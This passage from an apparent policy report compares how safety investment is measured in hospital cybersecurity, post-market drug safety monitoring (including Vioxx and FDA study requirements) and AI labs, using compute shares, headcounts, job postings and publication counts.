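Each extra 10 of security spending goes with a breach rate 10 points higher, but the third company's extra spending cut its risk by 15 points, because it would have had a 45% chance of a breach if it had spent only 10. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the correlation that security spending causes breaches.

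Kamiya and colleagues found that attackers were more likely to succeed against prominent companies, companies with more intangible assets such as brands and software, and companies whose boards paid less attention to risk. Prominent companies probably spend more on security than others, while companies with inattentive boards probably spend less. Without good data on both traits, a researcher who compares breach rates at high- and low-spending companies can't tell whether the comparison makes spending look more or less effective than it is.

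Following one company over time avoids some of this problem but creates another. A breach is partly bad luck, and many companies buy new protection just after one. If a company has a 10% chance of a breach each year, it has a 90% chance of avoiding another in the year after a breach, even if it changes nothing. A manager who bought new software after the breach could easily credit the software for that result.

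### Early, late and symbolic investment in hospitals

*How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) summarises a study by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson on whether the timing of security investment matters. They examined 2,386 US hospitals over five years, calling an investment proactive if a hospital made it before a breach and reactive if it followed one. Proactive investments were associated with lower rates of later security failures and were more cost-effective than reactive ones.

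There is good reason to expect security bought before a breach to work better than security bought after one, because a hospital that plans ahead can choose the protection that suits it best, while one that has just lost patient records may buy whatever would have stopped the last attack. But many of the hospitals that bought after a breach may have been easier targets from the start. Suppose weak hospitals have a 20% annual chance of a breach and strong ones 5%, and the same software halves the risk at either. If the strong hospitals buy early and the weak ones buy late, the early buyers end up at 2.5% and the late ones at 10%. Comparing the two groups would make buying early look four times as good, even though the software works equally well for both.

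In their full 2014 paper, Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investment was less effective when outside pressure prompted it. A hospital that chooses a precaution for itself presumably has a use for it and is more likely to keep it working. Rules that require particular purchases may therefore do less good than voluntary investment, but they can still help if the hospital would otherwise have bought nothing.

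Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When do IT Security Investments Matter?*, study the same problem by distinguishing symbolic from substantive adoption. A hospital adopts a security product symbolically if it buys it mainly to look responsible, and substantively if it builds the product into its daily work. US hospitals suit this question because the law requires a baseline of security spending and detailed data on that spending exist. Angst and colleagues argue that the two kinds of hospital benefit differently from their investments. According to Bana and colleagues' summary, symbolic adoption was less effective at preventing breaches.

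For example, two hospitals might each pay $500,000 for software that flags unusual access to patient records. One has staff who investigate every alert within an hour, and the other sends alerts to a mailbox nobody reads. Their budgets would show the same safety effort, and an inspector with a list of required products would approve both.

Bana and colleagues apply the same distinction to hiring. They treat security staff as substantive and lawyers and publicists as symbolic, because only security staff address the cause of a breach. This slightly understates what lawyers contribute, since a lawyer who makes sure that a company warns its customers quickly gives them time to cancel their cards, which reduces the external harm from the breach.

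## Drug companies: safety monitoring required by law after sale

Companies that sell medicines in the United States or the European Union must by law collect reports of side effects, pass them to regulators by fixed deadlines and sometimes run new studies of drugs already on the market. A company that left these reports unread would be breaking the law, whereas a hospital can leave security alerts unread and regulators may never notice.

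Safety monitoring has to continue after approval because earlier trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them has liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million later patients.

### From a doctor's report to a new warning

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with liver damage three weeks after the patient started a new medicine, and calls the manufacturer. An employee enters the case in the company's safety database, codes the symptoms with a standard medical dictionary, checks for duplicates and asks the doctor for missing details. A medical reviewer then decides whether the harm counts as serious and whether the label already mentions it. These decisions affect how soon the company has to report the case to the regulator. In the US, the report goes to the Food and Drug Administration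 (FDA). In the EU, it goes to a database that the European Medicines Agency runs and shares with national regulators.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reports a suspected side effect | Voluntary for most medicines | Depends on the country |
| Company reports a serious case | Within 15 days if the label doesn't mention the harm | Within 15 days |
| Company reports a non-serious case | In periodic reports | Within 90 days if it happened in Europe |
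| Search for patterns | Company and FDA | Company, European agency and national regulators |
| Change to the label | Company can add a warning at once, or the FDA can order one | Company applies for a change, or regulators require one |

A single case proves little, because the patient's liver might have failed without the medicine. Companies and regulators look for signals, which are possible links between a medicine and a harm that are worth investigating. One common method is to compare the share of reports that mention the harm. If 2% of reports about the new medicine (40 of 2,000) mention liver damage and 0.5% of reports about all other medicines do, the proportional reporting ratio is 4. Analysts often investigate when the ratio is above 2 and is based on at least three cases. The ratio doesn't measure the risk to a patient, because the database doesn't count people who took the medicine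 and stayed well, and because a news story can prompt a burst of reports.

EudraVigilance, the EU database, received 1.77 million reports about 1.1 million cases in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in the medicines they monitor. An EU expert committee then assessed 60 confirmed signals, some from national regulators, and recommended a label change for 26. Twelve needed only routine monitoring, and most of the others were still under assessment at the end of the year.

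That is one label change for every 68,000 reports, which shows how much routine work companies do for each discovery. The ratio makes the system look more wasteful than it is, because one new warning can protect millions of patients, and regulators also change labels after periodic reviews of each medicine.

EU law also requires each company to make one person responsible for this work. This "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" must live and work in Europe, oversee the company's safety system and answer regulators' questions about it. US law puts the duties on the company that holds the approval and doesn't require it to name an individual, although prosecutors can charge executives who had the power to prevent a violation. A named person has a personal reason to ask for a larger safety budget, as does a security chief who expects to be blamed for a breach.

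### What companies spend on drug safety

Much of a company's pharmacovigilance budget goes on handling individual reports. This work is known as case processing, and Schmider and colleagues (2019), in *Innovation in Pharmacovigilance*, call it the "strongest cost driver". Deloitte's *Transforming pharmacovigilance*, based on interviews in 2018 with executives at medium-sized and large drug companies, estimates that case processing takes up 40% to 85% of the budget and that a case costs $90 on average. An employee handled 300 or 400 reports a year at the least productive companies and 1,000 or 2,000 at the most productive.

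Deloitte sells automation to drug companies, so it benefits if they think they spend too much on routine work. It found that larger companies spent a bigger share of the budget on case management than smaller ones did. Another survey, reported in Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Per-product spending can top $2.5 million, finds Cutting Edge Information*, found a different pattern, with case management taking 48% of the budget at mid-size companies and 40% at small ones, but only 16% at large ones. The two surveys may have defined case management differently, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

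Breakthroughs' *AI in Drug Safety* reports that Pfizer processed about 1.4 million adverse events in 2019. At $90 per case, that would have cost $126 million if each case contained one event, or $63 million if the average case contained two. If case processing took 40% to 85% of Pfizer's pharmacovigilance budget, the whole budget would have been about $75 million to $315 million. That would have been about 1% to 4% of the roughly $8.7 billion Pfizer spent on research and development that year, and 0.5% to 2% of the $14.4 billion it spent on selling and administration.

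No reliable ratio exists for Pfizer or the industry. Drug companies rarely publish their pharmacovigilance budgets. They also generally record safety trials as research, even when a regulator has required them, and a single large trial can cost as much as processing a million adverse-event reports.

Nine in ten of the companies Deloitte interviewed said their main goal was to make case processing cheaper. They expected automation to save 30% per report. Deloitte put the growth in reports at 10% to 15% a year, and at 12% the added volume would cancel out the saving in just over three years. Recent growth has been much slower in Europe, where reports rose only 0.5% in 2025. If that continues, companies could spend the savings on investigating safety signals or cut the budget.

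### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from the American company Merck, in May 1999. Its selling point was that it harmed the stomach less than older painkillers. In a trial called VIGOR, about 8,000 people with arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older drug. Those who took Vioxx had half the rate of serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. The article on the trial, published in November 2000, reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. It left out three more in the Vioxx group, which Merck said had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.

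Merck attributed VIGOR's heart results to a protective effect of naproxen rather than to harm from Vioxx. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show which explanation was right. The FDA could ask Merck to run a trial that would settle the question, but could not require one. Merck added the heart results to the Vioxx label in April 2002, almost two years after giving them to the FDA.

The evidence of heart risk that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx came from a trial designed to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. Sales had reached about $2.5 billion in 2003, or about $200 million a month.

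Reports from doctors were unlikely to reveal this danger. At those rates, a doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would see one extra heart attack or stroke about every seven years. Older patients often have heart attacks anyway, so the doctor would have little reason to suspect the drug. Reporting works much better for rare and striking harms, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person.

David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the US. They applied the relative risks from trials to national prescription data, so their estimate depends on the drug having raised risk by the same proportion in ordinary patients as in trial patients.

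### What the lawsuits changed and what the law changed

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of about 27,000 lawsuits. The company had won most of the cases that reached a verdict, but had already spent more than $1 billion on its defence. It later paid another $950 million over its marketing of the drug and $830 million to shareholders.

The settlement equalled almost two years of Vioxx sales but was small compared with the harm. On Graham's lower estimate, it comes to about $55,000 for each extra case of heart disease. If only one in ten of those cases was fatal, the deaths alone would amount to a loss of $88 billion at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. Many victims could not have proved that Vioxx caused their heart attack, and Shavell's theory favours regulation over liability for this kind of harm.

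Merck withdrew Vioxx before most of the lawsuits began, so they did not cause the withdrawal. The lawsuits made a similar mistake more expensive for every drug company and made public internal documents on how Merck had handled the evidence, but they gave the FDA no new powers.

In September 2007, six weeks before the settlement, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The Act lets the FDA require a company to study a drug after approval to assess a known serious risk, investigate signs of one, or look for an unexpected one. The FDA can also order a new warning. The company has 30 days to respond to notice of the warning, and any discussion normally has to end within another 30 days. The Act also required companies to publish the results of more trials.

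Under this law, the FDA could have ordered a trial of heart risk in 2000. The result would have taken time, since the extra risk in the colon trial became clear only after about 18 months of treatment, but an answer in 2002 or 2003 would still have spared many patients harm.

Vioxx was one of several reasons for the Act. An expert committee had called for stronger FDA powers in 2006, and in May 2007 a study linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks. Outsiders can't tell how much other companies increased their safety budgets after Vioxx, because they have no consistent figures from before or after. The clearest effect of the Act is the number of studies the FDA now requires.

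### How many required studies companies finish

Companies had 1,636 required studies open at the end of September 2024, according to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, issued in April 2026. FDA had required more than half of them under its 2007 power.

| Why the FDA required the study | On schedule | Off schedule | Share off schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risks (2007 law) | 667 | 218 | 25% |
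| Use in children | 368 | 252 | 41% |
| Accelerated approval | 94 | 19 | 17% |
| Approval based on animal tests | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,147 | 489 | 30% |

All but four of the off-schedule studies were late, and companies had ended those four early. Among the 1,147 studies on schedule, 616 hadn't started because they weren't due to yet. The overall share on schedule therefore looks better whenever the FDA has recently added many requirements.

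Tracking the requirements set in a single year avoids this problem. The FDA set 316 in the 2018 fiscal year. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were behind schedule on 24%. The FDA had released companies from another 20%, and the remaining 21% were unfinished but on time. A release isn't always a failure, since better evidence may make a study pointless. But about a quarter of the 237 requirements that closed in the 2024 fiscal year ended because the study was no longer feasible or the company had withdrawn the drug.

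Some delays are hard to avoid. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. The FDA also generally measures lateness against the original timetable, even if it has since accepted that the company needs longer. Annual status reports are a clearer test of compliance because they don't depend on finding patients. Companies owed the FDA 750 of these reports in fiscal year 2024. They sent 78% on time and 9% late, and the FDA did not receive the other 13% during the year.

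A higher rate of recorded delay after the 2007 law could be a sign of better record-keeping rather than worse behaviour by companies. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that, before a contractor reviewed the records, only 7% of the studies open when the law passed were classed as delayed, while 63% hadn't begun. A study without a scheduled start date can't be recorded as starting late, and Congress had to tell the FDA to assign start and completion dates to the old studies.

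### Confirmatory trials before and after the 2022 reform

Companies have the strongest reason to delay when a study could end the sale of their drug. Accelerated approval creates this situation. Under it, the FDA approves drugs for serious conditions based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

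Suppose a drug earns $500 million a year in gross profit, and the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the trial will fail and end sales. Delaying the result by a year is then worth $200 million on average. If success would lead to wider use of the drug, the company also has a reason to finish the trial sooner, so a company that doubts its drug gains the most from delay.

Before the reform, confirmatory trials often ran late. HCPLive describes a study of drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to mid-2021. Of the 100 confirmatory trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the share that were late was 93% for diseases other than cancer. In 2022 a government inspector found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had trials past their original completion date (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and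 Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*).

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it approves a drug. The Act also made companies report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and sped up the procedure for withdrawing a drug whose benefit they fail to confirm. RAPS quotes Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, a senior FDA official, as saying that before the Act "we couldn't say no" to a drug that met the other criteria but whose trial wasn't done.

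The next table sets the available figures from before and after the reform side by side.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial begun by the time of approval | 100 of 133 cancer approvals | 10 of 11 new drugs approved in 2023 |
| Behind schedule | 35 of 104 drugs in 2022 | 19 of 113 required studies in September 2024 |
| Time to withdraw a drug when the company objected | 11 and 30 months | 7 months |

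All three measures improved, but none is strong evidence on its own. The 133 approvals come from *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, which covers 1992 to 2022 and includes only cases that had ended in full approval or withdrawal. The 2023 figure comes from Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. If the old rate of 75% had continued, the chance of seeing at least 10 out of 11 would have been about 20%. Pink Sheet's report that the FDA has begun to turn down drugs whose confirmatory trials aren't far enough along is more persuasive.

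The lateness figures count drugs in 2022 but studies in 2024. The 2024 group also includes studies of recently approved drugs, which have had less time to fall behind. The withdrawal times come from only three drugs: Avastin for breast cancer, Makena for preventing premature birth and Pepaxto for a blood cancer.

Part of the improvement began before the law, possibly because public attention had already increased enforcement. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since 2021. In most cases, the company gave up the approval voluntarily after the FDA asked. The agency started a programme to monitor cancer approvals in 2021, the year it faced heavy criticism for approving Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug with weak evidence of benefit.

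Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite figures showing that the average time before a cancer approval was withdrawn fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If the periods refer to the date of approval, the comparison overstates the change, because a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have stayed on the market for nine years.

Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue requirements for confirmatory trials in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late. One of the 24 concerned a lung cancer drug for which about 35,000 Americans might be eligible.

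Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study in which cancer drugs whose trials were already under way at approval gained full approval sooner. Drugs with larger benefits also tended to finish sooner, so some of the difference is probably due to better drugs rather than earlier trials.

The requirement is hardest on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans. It planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that the FDA would grant only on approval, so it couldn't easily start the trial before then. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let the company begin enrolling patients in the trial in early 2026. Strictly requiring the trial to start before approval would have protected patients from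 an unproven drug, but might have left the company unable to find out whether the drug worked.

### What makes companies comply

The regulator's strongest power is over the licence to sell. A company that violates a study requirement under the 2007 law without good cause can lose the right to ship the drug across state lines. A one-year ban on a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would cost the company far more than almost any study.

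The fines are much weaker. Under the 2007 law, they can't exceed $10 million in a single proceeding, even for a violation that continues after a warning. That is less than four days of sales for the same drug. Fines can still deter small violations, but they wouldn't outweigh the $200 million gain from delay in the earlier example.

A ban on sales is also difficult to use, because it hurts patients who need the drug. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Exondys 51, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirming the drug's benefit but kept selling it. After several patients had died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping another of its treatments, Elevidys. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency then allowed it again for patients who could still walk. A company that expects this kind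 of support has less to fear from missing a deadline.

The threat is more credible before approval, when no patients outside trials depend on the drug and the company loses sales every month it waits. This is probably why the 2022 reform focuses on getting the trial under way by the time of approval. An AI regulator would have similar leverage only if labs needed its permission to release a model.

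Because companies must report suspected side effects, inspectors can compare a company's database with the cases it has sent to regulators. In 2012 British inspectors found a serious breach of the rules at the Swiss company Roche, which had collected about 80,000 reports through a support programme for American patients without assessing them for side effects. About 15,000 of the reports concerned deaths, though many of the patients had been seriously ill. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the missing cases and concluded in 2013 that they didn't change the balance of benefit and risk for any of the medicines.

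Enforcement also needs staff, and drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's work on medicines. Since 2007 the agency has been free to spend these fees on monitoring a drug for as long as it is on sale. Congress has renewed the fee programme through the 2027 fiscal year. The fees give the FDA a steadier income than yearly budgets might, but they also give companies some influence. The FDA consulted industry, patient groups and doctors when it developed the programme's current terms, and companies have an interest in terms that favour quick reviews.

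### Too few reports and too many

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often drug side effects go unreported and found that, in the median study, 94% did. At that rate, if a drug harmed 1,000 people, a regulator might hear about 60. That can be enough to reveal a rare harm, but not to tell how common it is. Reports from European patients and consumers dropped by 11% in 2025, which could mean less harm or less reporting. Counts of AI incidents are ambiguous in the same way.

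Companies also send many reports that add nothing. Some have downloaded cases from the EU database, tidied them up and resubmitted them. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* reports that regulators asked them to stop unless they had new information, because this created duplicates. A company that fears a penalty for leaving out a report, but not for sending a useless one, will tend to send too many.

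The rules also make it easier to check whether a report arrived on time than whether anyone assessed it. In December 2025 the European Medicines Agency began sending companies automatic notices on how well they meet reporting deadlines. It has no equally simple measure of how carefully they look for signals. Arthur D. Little's *The future of pharmacovigilance* says that others in the industry often see the drug-safety department as a "post-box-like team" that collects data and passes it on. More than 70% of the companies in Deloitte's survey admitted weaknesses in their handling of signals.

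A European pilot scheme tested whether companies could do more of the analysis themselves. From February 2018 to December 2025, companies monitored EudraVigilance for selected substances and sent regulators 61 separate notices of possible signals. Regulators considered 13 valid and eventually confirmed one. Companies can also raise concerns in their periodic safety reports or apply directly to change a label, so the 61 notices don't cover everything they found. But regulators' own screening produced nearly all the signals the expert committee assessed, and the EU ended both the pilot and the duty to send separate notices in 2025.

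## What public data show about safety staff, money and compute at AI labs

No regulator publishes data on safety effort at AI labs comparable to the FDA's count of required drug studies that are behind schedule. People who want to measure that effort have to rely on one week of compute data from Anthropic, an old promise from OpenAI, a columnist's headcount, job advertisements and lists of published research.

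### Anthropic's compute in one week of July

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's own compute records. Safety research accounted for about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measures that the public could use to follow AI development. The other two are how much AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

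The 6% is probably too low as a measure of all safety work, because it excludes safety classifiers and mixed work that improves both safety and capability. If a tenth of the remaining research compute went to mixed work, including it would raise the share to about 15%. Anthropic hasn't said how much mixed work it does, so the total share is very uncertain.

The 6% figure excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety research's share of all Anthropic's compute would be smaller. If research took 70% of all compute, safety research would have used about 4% of the total.

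Press reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, about 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety work's share of the compute used for AI research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. The first reading is more likely, since Anthropic has a separate measure of how much research AI does.

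If the first reading is right, AI-driven work used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because safety's 12% share of anything larger would exceed the 6% that safety used in total. Safety's higher share of AI-driven work could mean that safety researchers hand more of their work to AI agents than their colleagues do. It could also mean that the largest training runs, which involve little safety research, don't count as AI-driven.

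A single week may be unrepresentative too. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100, and one large training run uses 40. When the run ends, safety's share of the compute in use rises to 10% until the next run starts, although the safety researchers' work hasn't changed. Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes and accepts that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff.

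A few days before the figures came out, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, including research, public information and support for regulation. This broader claim could be true even if safety gets only 6% of research compute, because policy work needs hardly any compute. But Amodei gave no unit or total, so nobody can check the claim.

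Amodei also argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that labs must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. On this view, a lab could double the share of its resources that goes to safety, and prevention could still fall behind model improvements.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

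The promise covered a fixed amount of compute, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company grew. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. The promise would cover more compute if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

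Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. The sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year (a quarter as much in total), or very little at first and most of it in the last year.

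Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI that month, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. His statement supports the anonymous accounts, though he had just resigned after disagreements with the company's leaders. Without records of what the team received, outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI fell short of its promise.

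Even an exact figure for the Superalignment team wouldn't give OpenAI's total safety share, because other teams tested models before release and trained them to refuse dangerous requests. The 20% OpenAI promised also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI's percentage was a share of a fixed stock of compute and covered one research programme, while Anthropic measured how it divided its research compute in one week.

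### Compute reports that an auditor could check

Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 that labs publish regular, audited reports on their compute. Their aim is to make a slowdown in AI development possible to verify, but the same records would also show how much compute goes to safety. The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who started it, how long it ran and which data it used.
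2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

The second step, converting chip-hours into computing power, can change the safety share a good deal. Suppose safety researchers use 10 of every 100 chip-hours, but on old chips, and everyone else's chips are 2.5 times as powerful. Safety's share is then 10% of chip-hours but only about 4% of computing power. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to include the conversion rates.

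The logs would also link each monitoring job to the work it monitors. An auditor could then calculate the compute overhead for each kind of work and check figures such as OpenAI's 20%.

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the jobs in the log are what the company says they are and that the company isn't running other jobs on chips missing from the log. A law that required only monitoring could need both checks, because the company could otherwise switch off its monitoring on chips the auditor didn't know about.

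Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with two sample reports, one for a lab developing AI at full speed and one for a lab that has slowed down. The percentages in both are invented.

| Use of compute (invented figures) | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
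| Idle, or customer use that feeds into training | 9% | 8% |

If all the "other research" is safety research, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%. The amount of compute that safety researchers get rises by much less, from 4% of the total to 11%. The rest of the change comes from the cut to capabilities research. If a regulator set a target for the safety share, a lab could therefore raise its share a lot while doing little extra safety work. The example is invented, so the match between its 6% and Anthropic's real figure is not evidence that Anthropic's figure is typical.

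Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that, with additional measures, an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even then. That would be accurate enough to tell whether capabilities research had fallen from 64% of compute to 19%. But if the error is 6% of all the lab's compute, it is larger than the full-speed lab's entire share for safety research.

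Companies could also misreport without anybody lying. An employee might count a borderline computing job as safety work, or a team might move some research to another company's chips. Dean and Larsen want false statements in the reports to carry legal consequences. They suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks that a California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish, and later in their financial reports. A chief executive who could be liable for an error would have a reason to check the figures before signing.

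### Counting safety staff

Staff figures come mostly from outsiders. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, and gives a count of roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees between them, so about 3.4% were full-time safety staff.

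The average covers labs that differ widely. According to Mentat, the count includes about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat also objects that the column doesn't define safety work.

The share depends on how safety staff are defined, because many people work on safety for only part of their time. If another 1,000 employees each spent a fifth of their time on it, they would add the equivalent of 200 full-time staff and raise the share from 3.4% to 5.2%. The share also depends on the total used, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and accountants. If 40% of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, the 373 safety staff would equal 8.5% of that group.

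Companies know these numbers but rarely have to reveal them, although X had to in Australia. The Future of Life Institute asks AI companies about their safety teams in the survey for its AI Safety Index, but it can't force them to answer, and each company decides whom to count as safety staff.

Headcounts may also become less informative as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still directed or shared in the rest, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic used Claude to judge how automated each task was, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. But a lab could now expand its safety research by giving the same people more AI agents, and its headcount would not show the increase.

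Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open positions at leading labs in early March.

| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

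Much of the growth in sales positions was in technical jobs that help customers adopt AI. These jobs rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

Denain and Hutcheson do not count safety positions separately. Some are in research, but others could be in security, policy or the teams that deal with misuse, so safety's share of openings could be larger than research's. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. With numbers this small, a few new safety positions could noticeably change the mix.

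Job listings are also a poor guide to the size of the existing team. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing might lead to ten hires or none, and that a group with 20 openings could be large and growing or brand new. A team with high turnover will also advertise more.

The rise in sales hiring suggests that safety's share of staff could fall even while safety teams grow. If a lab with 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, hires another 1,000, 50 of them in safety, its safety team grows by half but drops from 10% to 7.5% of staff. Whether the lab has become less careful depends on what the new employees do. A larger sales force may bring in more customers, whose use of the product needs more monitoring, but hiring salespeople doesn't make each model harder to test.

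### Dissolved teams and dismissals

OpenAI has dissolved several groups with a role in safety or in preparing for more powerful AI:

- Superalignment, in May 2024. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.
- AGI Readiness, in October 2024. This group advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left the company.
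- Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Its six or seven members helped staff and the public understand the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Its head, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist.

These closures are weak evidence that OpenAI reduced its total safety effort, because many of the staff moved to other teams. Team names can also mislead, since Mission Alignment did little of the technical work that researchers usually call alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. A list of closures also leaves out new teams, such as Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had created only a month before it dissolved AGI Readiness.

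However, people who move to other teams may lose some of their influence. A separate safety team has a leader who can ask for compute and object to a launch. If its members join product teams, they will report to managers who may have to meet a release date. But a safety researcher who works beside the people building a model can find problems earlier and may have less trouble getting them fixed. Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's safety effort continued, and they had the same difficulty when Microsoft closed its Trustworthy Computing group.

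The loss of the Superalignment team was more serious in one respect, because OpenAI had promised that programme a specific amount of compute. Once the team was gone, outsiders could not easily tell which researchers were entitled to the remaining compute.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

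The three dismissed researchers made up 1.5% of OpenAI's safety staff if it had about 200, so the direct loss of working time was small. They were more concerned that their colleagues would become less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, oversight at OpenAI could weaken without any change in its staff or budget. The public accounts don't show which side is right about why the researchers were dismissed.

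### What the labs publish

Research publications are easier to count than staff. The January 2026 study *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog dating back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's dating back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. It classified each item as safety research or not based on its title alone.

Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised the author most, but the author suggested that the company's safety research might have stayed the same while it published more about products such as its programming tool, Claude Code.

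One reader of the version posted for discussion pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work. The author agreed that a second version should include it. Another reader argued that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, though many still share commercially useful safety research. The author had expected successful capabilities research to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that much of it never is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share.

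This secrecy can strongly affect the result. For example, a hypothetical lab completes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects in a year. It publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capabilities projects, so safety makes up 75% of its publications but only 20% of its research. The next year it does the same work but publishes 20 of the capabilities projects. Safety's share of publications drops to 43%, although its share of research is still 20%.

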